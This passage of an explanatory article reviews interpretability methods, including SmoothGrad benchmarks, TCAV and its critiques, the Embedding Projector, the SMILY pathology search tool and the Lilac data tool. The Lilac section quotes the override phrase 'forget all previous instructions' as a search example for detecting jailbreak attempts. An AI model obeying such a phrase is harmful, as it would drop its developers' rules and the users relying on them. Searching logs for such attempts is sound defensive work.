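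The 52 percent figure is for both kinds of map together, not SmoothGrad alone. The two kinds never both conveyed the right answer. The experiment also does not show whether people erred because a map was wrong or because they misread a correct one, and the workers were not specialists. But its finding about confidence matters for any study that asks people how much they like a map, because such ratings measure how persuasive the map is, and a wrong map can be persuasive. In 2026, for example, Bhusal and colleagues had 65 graduate students with computer vision experience rate whether gradient maps were sufficient to understand a decision and whether they trusted the classification.

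### Removing pixels and retraining

Another way to test a map without relying on visual judgment is to delete the pixels it ranks highest and measure how much the classifier's accuracy falls. But a network may also fail because it has never seen pictures with missing pixels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a standard classifier, ResNet-50, fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent. A new network trained on pictures with the same kind of damage reached 63.53 percent, so most of the drop came from the first network's unfamiliarity with such pictures.

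Their benchmark, remove-and-retrain, therefore trains a new network each time. The team made a map for every training and test image, replaced between 10 and 90 percent of the pixels, starting with the highest ranked, and trained five networks from scratch on the result. The lower their accuracy, the better the map had identified useful pixels. For comparison, the team also removed pixels at random and by an edge filter. With 90 percent of the pixels gone, accuracy on photographs of food (Food-101) and birds (Birdsnap) was as follows:

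| How the team ranked the pixels | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 84.54% | 66.65% |
| At random | 68.37% | 38.12% |
| Edge filter | 69.58% | 44.33% |
| Plain gradient | 78.36% | 56.08% |
| SmoothGrad | 83.14% | 65.02% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 8.34% | 12.40% |
| VarGrad | 15.69% | 9.23% |

Removing the 90 percent of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest lowered accuracy on Food-101 by only 1.4 percentage points, so the 10 percent it ranked lowest contained almost all the information a network needed. Removing pixels at random lowered accuracy far more, and even the plain gradient identified important pixels better than SmoothGrad did. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each gradient before averaging, did far better than random selection. Removing the pixels it ranked highest reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 11.09 percent.

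The sign of the gradients probably explains part of the poor score. Suppose three pixels have average gradients of +3, 0 and −3. A ranking by signed value puts the −3 pixel last, so the benchmark deletes the uninfluential 0 pixel before the influential −3 pixel. Hooker and colleagues found that squaring a single gradient map, without any averaging, moved it from worse than random to slightly better than random. Their formula for ordinary SmoothGrad keeps the signs, whereas Smilkov's team displayed absolute values for ImageNet photographs, so the poor score doesn't apply directly to the pictures in the 2017 paper.

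Squaring before averaging also changes what the map measures, because

average of the squares = (average)² + variance

Hooker and colleagues observed that the average gradient is often much smaller than the average squared gradient. When this happens, the squared map mostly shows the variance, which is how much a pixel's gradient fluctuates from one noisy copy to the next. VarGrad, which shows only the variance, scored about as well. In this benchmark, the size of the fluctuations identified useful pixels far better than the average gradient did, which challenges SmoothGrad's premise that the fluctuations are meaningless and should be averaged out. The team left the reason to future research.

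Hooker and colleagues report that this unpublished squared variant is the default in SmoothGrad's released code, so many users may have seen the better-performing maps without knowing it.

The benchmark has weaknesses too. It tests a map of one network by training another, which may rely on different clues. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so deleting scattered pixels does much less harm than blanking out a whole object. The squared variant and VarGrad appeared to remove whole objects, so some of their lead may come from deleting compact regions. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that the positions of the missing pixels give the new network an extra clue. These weaknesses don't make SmoothGrad's score good, but they are a reason not to treat the gaps in the table as exact differences in quality.

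### Later theory and a proposed repair

In 2021 Agarwal and colleagues proved that SmoothGrad is equivalent to a method that uses no gradients. LIME explains a prediction by altering the input many times, recording the outputs and fitting a simple model to them. The team's variant, C-LIME, adds Gaussian noise and fits a weighted sum. With enough samples, its weight for pixel *i* equals the SmoothGrad value, and both are

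cov(*S*(*a*), *a*ᵢ) / *σ*²

Here *a* is a noisy copy of the image, *S*(*a*) is its class score and cov is the covariance. If the score tends to rise when noise brightens a pixel, that pixel gets a positive value. SmoothGrad thus gives the weights of the best linear fit to the score across the noisy copies.

The proof also gives a limit on how abruptly a map can change between nearby images. If the gradient never exceeds *G*, the change in the map is at most *G*/(2*σ*) times the change in the image, so doubling the noise halves the limit. This holds for the ideal average over unlimited samples. When samples are finite, the team showed that the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, while their guarantee for C-LIME requires far more samples on large inputs. In experiments on shopping and financial data, both methods needed fewer samples than the theory requires,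 and SmoothGrad settled faster. Stability is useful but doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a map that was the same for every image would be perfectly stable.

The equivalence also shows how much SmoothGrad depends on the noisy copies, some of which are not valid images. A white pixel is at the maximum value, so about half of its noisy values exceed it. In *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) checked 1,000 ImageNet photographs with 50 noisy copies each. Every photograph produced values outside the valid range, and these values made up 12.62 percent of all pixel samples. The team argues that they cause speckle that remains no matter how many copies SmoothGrad averages.

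Their method, AdaptGrad, gives each pixel its own noise level, based on its distance from the nearer end of the range of pixel values. At the recommended setting, *σ* is that distance divided by about 2.24. On a scale from 0 to 255, a pixel at 200 is 55 away from the maximum and gets a *σ* of about 25, while a pixel at 250 gets about 2. A pure black or white pixel gets no noise, so AdaptGrad should do little smoothing on MNIST's white digits.

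The AdaptGrad maps looked cleaner and scored higher on sparseness, a measure of how concentrated a map is. On the classifier VGG16, AdaptGrad scored 0.561 and SmoothGrad 0.533. The plain gradient also scored higher than SmoothGrad, at 0.542, which suggests that sparseness is a poor measure of clarity. Zhou, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such measures are indirect and that using less noise can leave more of the original speckle. They identified a real flaw in SmoothGrad's sampling, but their main evidence that AdaptGrad fixes it is again how the maps look.

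### SmoothGrad on current image models

Most of these tests used convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and let the patches exchange information. In August 2026, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 methods on one convolutional network and seven transformers, using 1,000 photographs with the objects outlined. They took absolute values of every map, so the sign could not spoil the ranking. The results for ResNet-50 and for ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, include:

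| Measure | Gradient, ResNet-50 | SmoothGrad, ResNet-50 | Gradient, ViT-B/16 | SmoothGrad, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the brightest pixel is in a box around the object | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Share of the map's total value on the object itself | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Change in the map after small changes to the image (lower is steadier) | 0.770 | 0.242 | 2.692 | 0.699 |
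| Faithfulness correlation | −0.006 | −0.005 | −0.027 | −0.004 |

SmoothGrad had the best average rank for placing its brightest pixel in the box. The boxes are large, though, and a random point lands inside one 61 percent of the time. The share of the map on the object is a stricter measure. SmoothGrad put 37 to 46 percent of its map there, depending on the network, compared with 18 percent for a random map. No method exceeded 60 percent. VarGrad matched or beat SmoothGrad on all eight networks by this measure, but its maps were very unstable on some of them. SmoothGrad was more stable than the plain gradient on all eight, as expected from the theory.

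The faithfulness correlation measures whether altering the pixels that a map rates highly changes the output more. It was close to zero for every method, and the differences were too small to rank the methods. A second faithfulness measure was inconclusive, with SmoothGrad's score ranging from −0.328 on one network to 0.132 on another. SmoothGrad is a quick and fairly stable way to find the part of a picture a classifier probably responds to, but neither this benchmark nor remove-and-retrain gives evidence that its ordinary average ranks individual pixels by their influence better than a plain gradient does.

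Researchers have not settled how to test faithfulness. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, warns that results depend on how many pixels a tester alters at a time, what replaces them, and whether the tester tracks the score of the predicted label or the correct one. Researchers still value gradient maps for their speed. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes them as useful for quick inspection and debugging, but repeats the 2018 warning that an attractive map may not reflect the model.

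Some researchers now build the map into the classifier. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) redesigned a transformer so that patches no longer exchange information directly, and a separate summary collects a contribution from each. The class score is the sum of these contributions. If patches on a cat's head contribute 7 points and the rest of the picture 3, the score is 10 and the map shows these numbers. The redesign reduces accuracy somewhat, and it cannot explain a network already trained in the ordinary way.

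## Finding meaning in embeddings, concept directions and training data

A saliency map covers one picture at a time. Engineers look at a network's embeddings to see how it relates thousands of pictures, songs or words to one another. An embedding is a list of numbers that places an item as a point in a space, usually so that similar items lie close together. Embeddings with two numbers per item can be plotted on a flat surface, but many have hundreds of numbers, which is too many dimensions to draw.

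The individual numbers in an embedding rarely mean anything by themselves. In a table of patients, one column might be age and another blood pressure, but the 57th number in a song's embedding has no such name. The meaning is in where the points lie relative to one another.

### The Embedding Projector

In *Embedding Projector*, Smilkov, Reif and colleagues (2016) presented a web tool for exploring embedding spaces. They had informally interviewed engineers and researchers at Google about how they used, or wanted to use, embeddings. Three tasks came up repeatedly: inspecting a point's neighbours, seeing the overall shape of the data and its clusters, and finding meaningful directions.

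Someone building a song recommender, for example, might check that "Stairway to Heaven" is close to another Led Zeppelin song, such as "Whole Lotta Love", and not to a Disney song like "Let It Go". When the user clicks on a point, the Projector lists its nearest neighbours and their distances. The user can also isolate those points and lay them out again without the rest. This is a good way to catch gross errors, but a few sensible neighbourhoods are little evidence that the thousands of unchecked ones are also sensible.

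The tool has to reduce hundreds of dimensions to two or three to show clusters, which always loses some information. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the points spread out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on. The Projector computes ten of these directions and lets the user choose two or three as axes. PCA keeps the broad layout of the data but can hide differences. For example, the points (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 5) are 5 units apart, but they land on the same spot if the picture leaves out the third coordinate. Flattening can only bring points closer together, so points far apart in a PCA picture are also far apart in the original data, but points that touch in the picture may not be close in the data.

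The other method, t-SNE, is designed to keep neighbours together. It converts the distances between points into probabilities that they are neighbours, then moves the points on the page until the probabilities there match the originals as closely as possible. The exact distance between far-apart points hardly affects the result. Suppose the probability falls off in proportion to e^(−*d*²/2), where *d* is the distance. At a distance of 1 this is 0.61. At 10 it is about 10⁻²² and at 20 about 10⁻⁸⁷, both effectively zero, so almost nothing in the method makes the gap of 20 wider on the page than the gap of 10. t-SNE also adjusts the fall-off around each point so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, which makes tight and loose clusters come out at similar sizes.

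Distances in a t-SNE picture are not a reliable measure of difference. Two clusters that appear far apart may be no more different than two that lie side by side, and a wide cluster may be no more varied than a narrow one. Smilkov and colleagues recommended t-SNE for looking at both neighbours and clusters, without giving this warning. The Embedding Projector's list of neighbours is a safer guide because it uses distances in the original space.

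The Projector's most original feature helped users find meaningful directions in an embedding. Earlier research on word embeddings had found that subtracting the point for "man" from the point for "woman" gives a kind of "female" direction, but Smilkov's team knew of no tool that helped people look for others. In the Projector, the user types two searches. The program averages the points whose labels match each search and uses the line from one average to the other as an axis.

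Suppose the centres are (1, 2) and (4, 6), and the user wants to place the point (4, 2) on the axis:

1. Subtract the first centre from the second: (4, 6) − (1, 2) = (3, 4). This arrow is 5 units long, so an arrow one unit long in the same direction is (0.6, 0.8).
2. Subtract the first centre from the point: (4, 2) − (1, 2) = (3, 0).
3. Multiply the matching entries and add: 3 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 1.8.

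The point lies 1.8 units along the axis from the first centre, a little over a third of the way to the second. It is also 2.4 units off to the side, a distance that its position along the axis doesn't reflect.

The team tried this on about 35,000 common email phrases from Smart Reply, Google's system for suggesting replies, and found a "surprisingly regular relationship" between phrases ending in periods and phrases ending in exclamation points. But the program can draw an axis between the centres of any two groups of points, even random ones. And even if a direction reflects a real pattern, the network may not use it to compute its answer.

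### Testing a direction with TCAV

TCAV, or testing with concept activation vectors, addresses both problems. Been Kim, Martin Wattenberg, Justin Gilmer, Carrie Cai, James Wexler, Fernanda Viégas and Rory Sayres wrote the TCAV paper and thanked Smilkov, who was not an author, for "helpful discussions".

Say an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter to a neural network's "zebra" score. The analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network and records the activations at one layer. A linear classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the two groups of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing to the striped side.

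The program then takes each zebra photograph and calculates whether the class score would rise if the activations moved slightly in that direction:

sensitivity = (gradient of the class score with respect to the activations) · CAV

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products, as in the Projector example. If a layer had only two units, with a gradient of (2, −1) and a CAV of (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity would be 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. This is above zero, so the photograph counts toward the TCAV score. If 80 of 100 zebra photographs count, the score is 0.8.

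Even random pictures produce a CAV, so a CAV may be meaningless. To check for this, Kim and colleagues train the CAV repeatedly, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and use a t-test to see whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. A meaningless direction may raise the network's zebra output for nearly every zebra picture in one run and lower it in the next, so its TCAV scores should average about 0.5 over many runs. In one layer of a network, the concept "dotted" got a high TCAV score for zebras, and the test correctly rejected it.

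In two widely used image classifiers, the concept "red" mattered for identifying fire engines and "female" for aprons, though the networks had no labels for colour or gender. On the captioned pictures that had misled people reading saliency maps, TCAV closely matched what each network relied on. The team also tested a network that grades diabetic eye disease. Aneurysms had a fairly high score for the mild grade, although doctors associate them with a more serious one. The network also often mistook mild cases for moderate ones. A doctor who saw this said she would want to tell the network to give aneurysms less weight in mild cases.

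### Later criticism of concept vectors

A TCAV score uses only the sign of each sensitivity, so sensitivities of 3 and 0.001 count equally, even though a slightly different set of example pictures could turn 0.001 into −0.001. According to *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026), collecting more examples does not fix this. The CAV itself stabilizes, but if a concept has little or no influence, the signs remain close to random. The scores are therefore least reliable for borderline concepts, where analysts most need them to be reliable.

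Schnoor and colleagues propose replacing each yes-or-no value with Φ(*α* × sensitivity), where Φ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and *α* sets its steepness. With *α* = 1, a sensitivity of 3 counts as 0.999, while 0.001 counts as 0.5004 and −0.001 as 0.4996, so a tiny change in the CAV makes only a tiny change in the score. They also argue for using all the examples to build one good CAV, rather than splitting them among many and averaging the scores, as analysts usually do.

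A smoother count doesn't help if the CAV represents something other than the intended concept. *ICON decomposition* (2026) points out that a concept's score includes the influence of other concepts that tend to occur with it. If most of the striped pictures also contain grass, part of the "striped" direction may represent grass. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes earlier findings that a concept's direction also changes with the layer and with the concept's position in the image. *GCAV* (2025) proposes merging the vectors from different layers into one, which may make results more consistent across layers but does not by itself separate stripes from grass.

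In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) checked how often TCAV is right when the answer is known. They trained 16 classifiers on skin images, each to detect one of four features that doctors look for in melanoma, such as pigmentation. They paired the training images so that the other features differed little. TCAV identified the right feature for 11 of the 12 convolutional networks but none of the four vision transformers. The sample is small, but the result is worrying given how common transformers now are.

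The team's own method, which uses an image generator to add or remove a feature and measures how the classifier responds, was right for all 16. The generator was trained on the same labels that defined the right answers, which may have given the method an advantage. The method also passed 12 more tests with labels from a separate model, but the team did not run TCAV on those. They also tried the version of TCAV in the software library Captum, but 95.8 percent of its scores were exactly 0 or 1, so the scores could hardly be used to rank concepts.

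### SMILY, a search tool for pathologists

Smilkov co-authored *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019), which introduced SMILY (Similar Medical Images Like Yours), a tool built on concept vectors. Pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, often look up similar past cases when they are unsure. But images can be similar in many ways, and a program may match the inflammation when the pathologist cares about the glands.

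SMILY runs the doctor's image through an existing network to get an embedding of 128 numbers, then shows the past images whose embeddings are nearest, along with their diagnoses. The doctor can crop the image to the part that matters, pick good results as examples, or move sliders for concepts such as "fused glands".

To make the sliders, two pathologists marked which concepts they saw in 100 images, and a linear classifier learned a CAV for each one. Twenty labelled images were enough to get close to the direction learned from all of them. Moving a slider shifts the query:

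new query = old query + (slider setting) × CAV

If the query is at (4, 2), the CAV is (0.6, 0.8) and the slider is at +0.5, the new query is (4.3, 2.4), and SMILY shows the images nearest to that point. A doctor can immediately see whether a direction brings up images that match its name. The slider does not change the network or use a class score, so it cannot show why a classifier made a decision.

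During development, doctors who moved the slider toward less "fused glands" expected to see separate glands, but sometimes they got tissue with no glands at all. The classifier had learned to distinguish fused glands from random images, so the opposite direction could represent anything other than fused glands. The team fixed this by replacing the random images with examples of the opposite concept.

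To test the sliders, pathologists compared results with and without them for four concepts and 40 query images, without knowing which results used a slider. The slider results contained more of the wanted concept in 99 percent of cases, and the average rating for its presence rose from 2.6 to 5.4 out of 7. Picking example images increased the concept's presence in 82 percent of cases.

In a second study, 12 pathologists each assessed six prostate images on which earlier diagnoses had conflicted. They used SMILY for three and a conventional search page for the other three. Their average ratings, out of 7, included:

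| Rating | SMILY | Conventional search |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images for diagnosis | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Effort (lower is better) | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Trust in the system's capability | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Would use it in practice | 5.6 | 2.7 |

All 12 doctors preferred SMILY. Their ratings are for the whole set of tools, not just the sliders. The doctors could also tell which version had the extra controls, so some of their enthusiasm may have been for the novelty.

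The doctors trusted SMILY more, but which interface they used had no significant effect on their diagnostic accuracy (p = 0.55). The paper's abstract describes this as no loss in accuracy, but the study can't establish that. With only 36 diagnoses per interface, it could easily have missed a modest gain or loss. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that finding subtle differences would take a full clinical trial.

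The Fused Glands slider also had a problem. At its maximum, it brought up some images of benign stroma, the supporting tissue around glands, because small dots in that tissue look like heavily fused glands. Another pathologist, who had to guess what each slider stood for from the images alone, made three extra guesses for this one. Mistakes with this concept matter because the extent of gland fusion helps doctors decide between two grades of prostate cancer. The team suggested adding lookalikes such as stroma to the negative examples.

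Some doctors used the tools to investigate the search itself. When SMILY returned something unexpected, they wondered whether the program had made a mistake or they had missed something, so they cropped out the suspicious part and searched again. Cai and colleagues also warn that a doctor can keep refining a search until the results match the diagnosis they already had in mind.

### Lilac

Lilac, the tool from Smilkov and Thorat's startup, also relied on embeddings. A data set for training a language model may contain millions of documents, too many for anyone to read. Lilac's documentation describes a program that runs on the user's computer and offers several ways to find out what such a data set contains.

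Unlike keyword search, which finds exact words, semantic search compares embeddings, so it can find passages with a similar meaning in different words. *Fine-tune your LLMs with LangSmith and Lilac*, a guide from LangChain, a company that makes tools for language model applications, includes an example search for "forget all previous instructions", a phrase people use to try to make a chatbot ignore its developers' rules. A developer could use the results to see how often users attempt this and how the chatbot responds.

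Lilac groups similar documents into clusters and uses a language model to title each one. In a demonstration, it sorted 4.3 million documents from OpenOrca, a public data set, into 36,000 clusters. It also detects each document's language, flags email addresses and passwords, and finds near-duplicates, which a model might otherwise memorize. Users can label documents one at a time or by rule, such as marking every text under 1,000 characters as "short", and then export the data without unwanted documents.

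Lilac's concept feature resembles the method for making a CAV. The user supplies text that fits a concept and text that doesn't, and the program uses embeddings to find more that fits. Ready-made concepts included toxicity and profanity. The documentation builds a "spam" concept from three examples: one ordinary sentence as the negative and two strings of random characters as the positives. That concept might find gibberish but could miss a fluently written advertisement, because it is learned only from those examples. The documentation calls concept search "much more controllable and powerful" than semantic search but gives no measurements.

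When Databricks bought Lilac in 2024, it planned to add the technology to Mosaic AI, its tools for building and running AI models. Databricks executives wrote in the announcement that Lilac's team had designed the product to check model outputs for "bias or toxicity" and to prepare training data, as quoted in VentureBeat's *Databricks acquires Lilac to supercharge data quality efforts for gen AI apps*. Databricks' own MosaicML team was already using Lilac, according to CRN's *Databricks Expands GenAI Data Capabilities With Latest Acquisition* (2024).

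The open-source project was short-lived. According to a notice on the code page for Databricks' *Lilac*, the owner archived the repository on 25 July 2025, making it read-only. Version 0.3.9 is still on PyPI, the public index of Python software, under the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone can install the tool or develop their own version.
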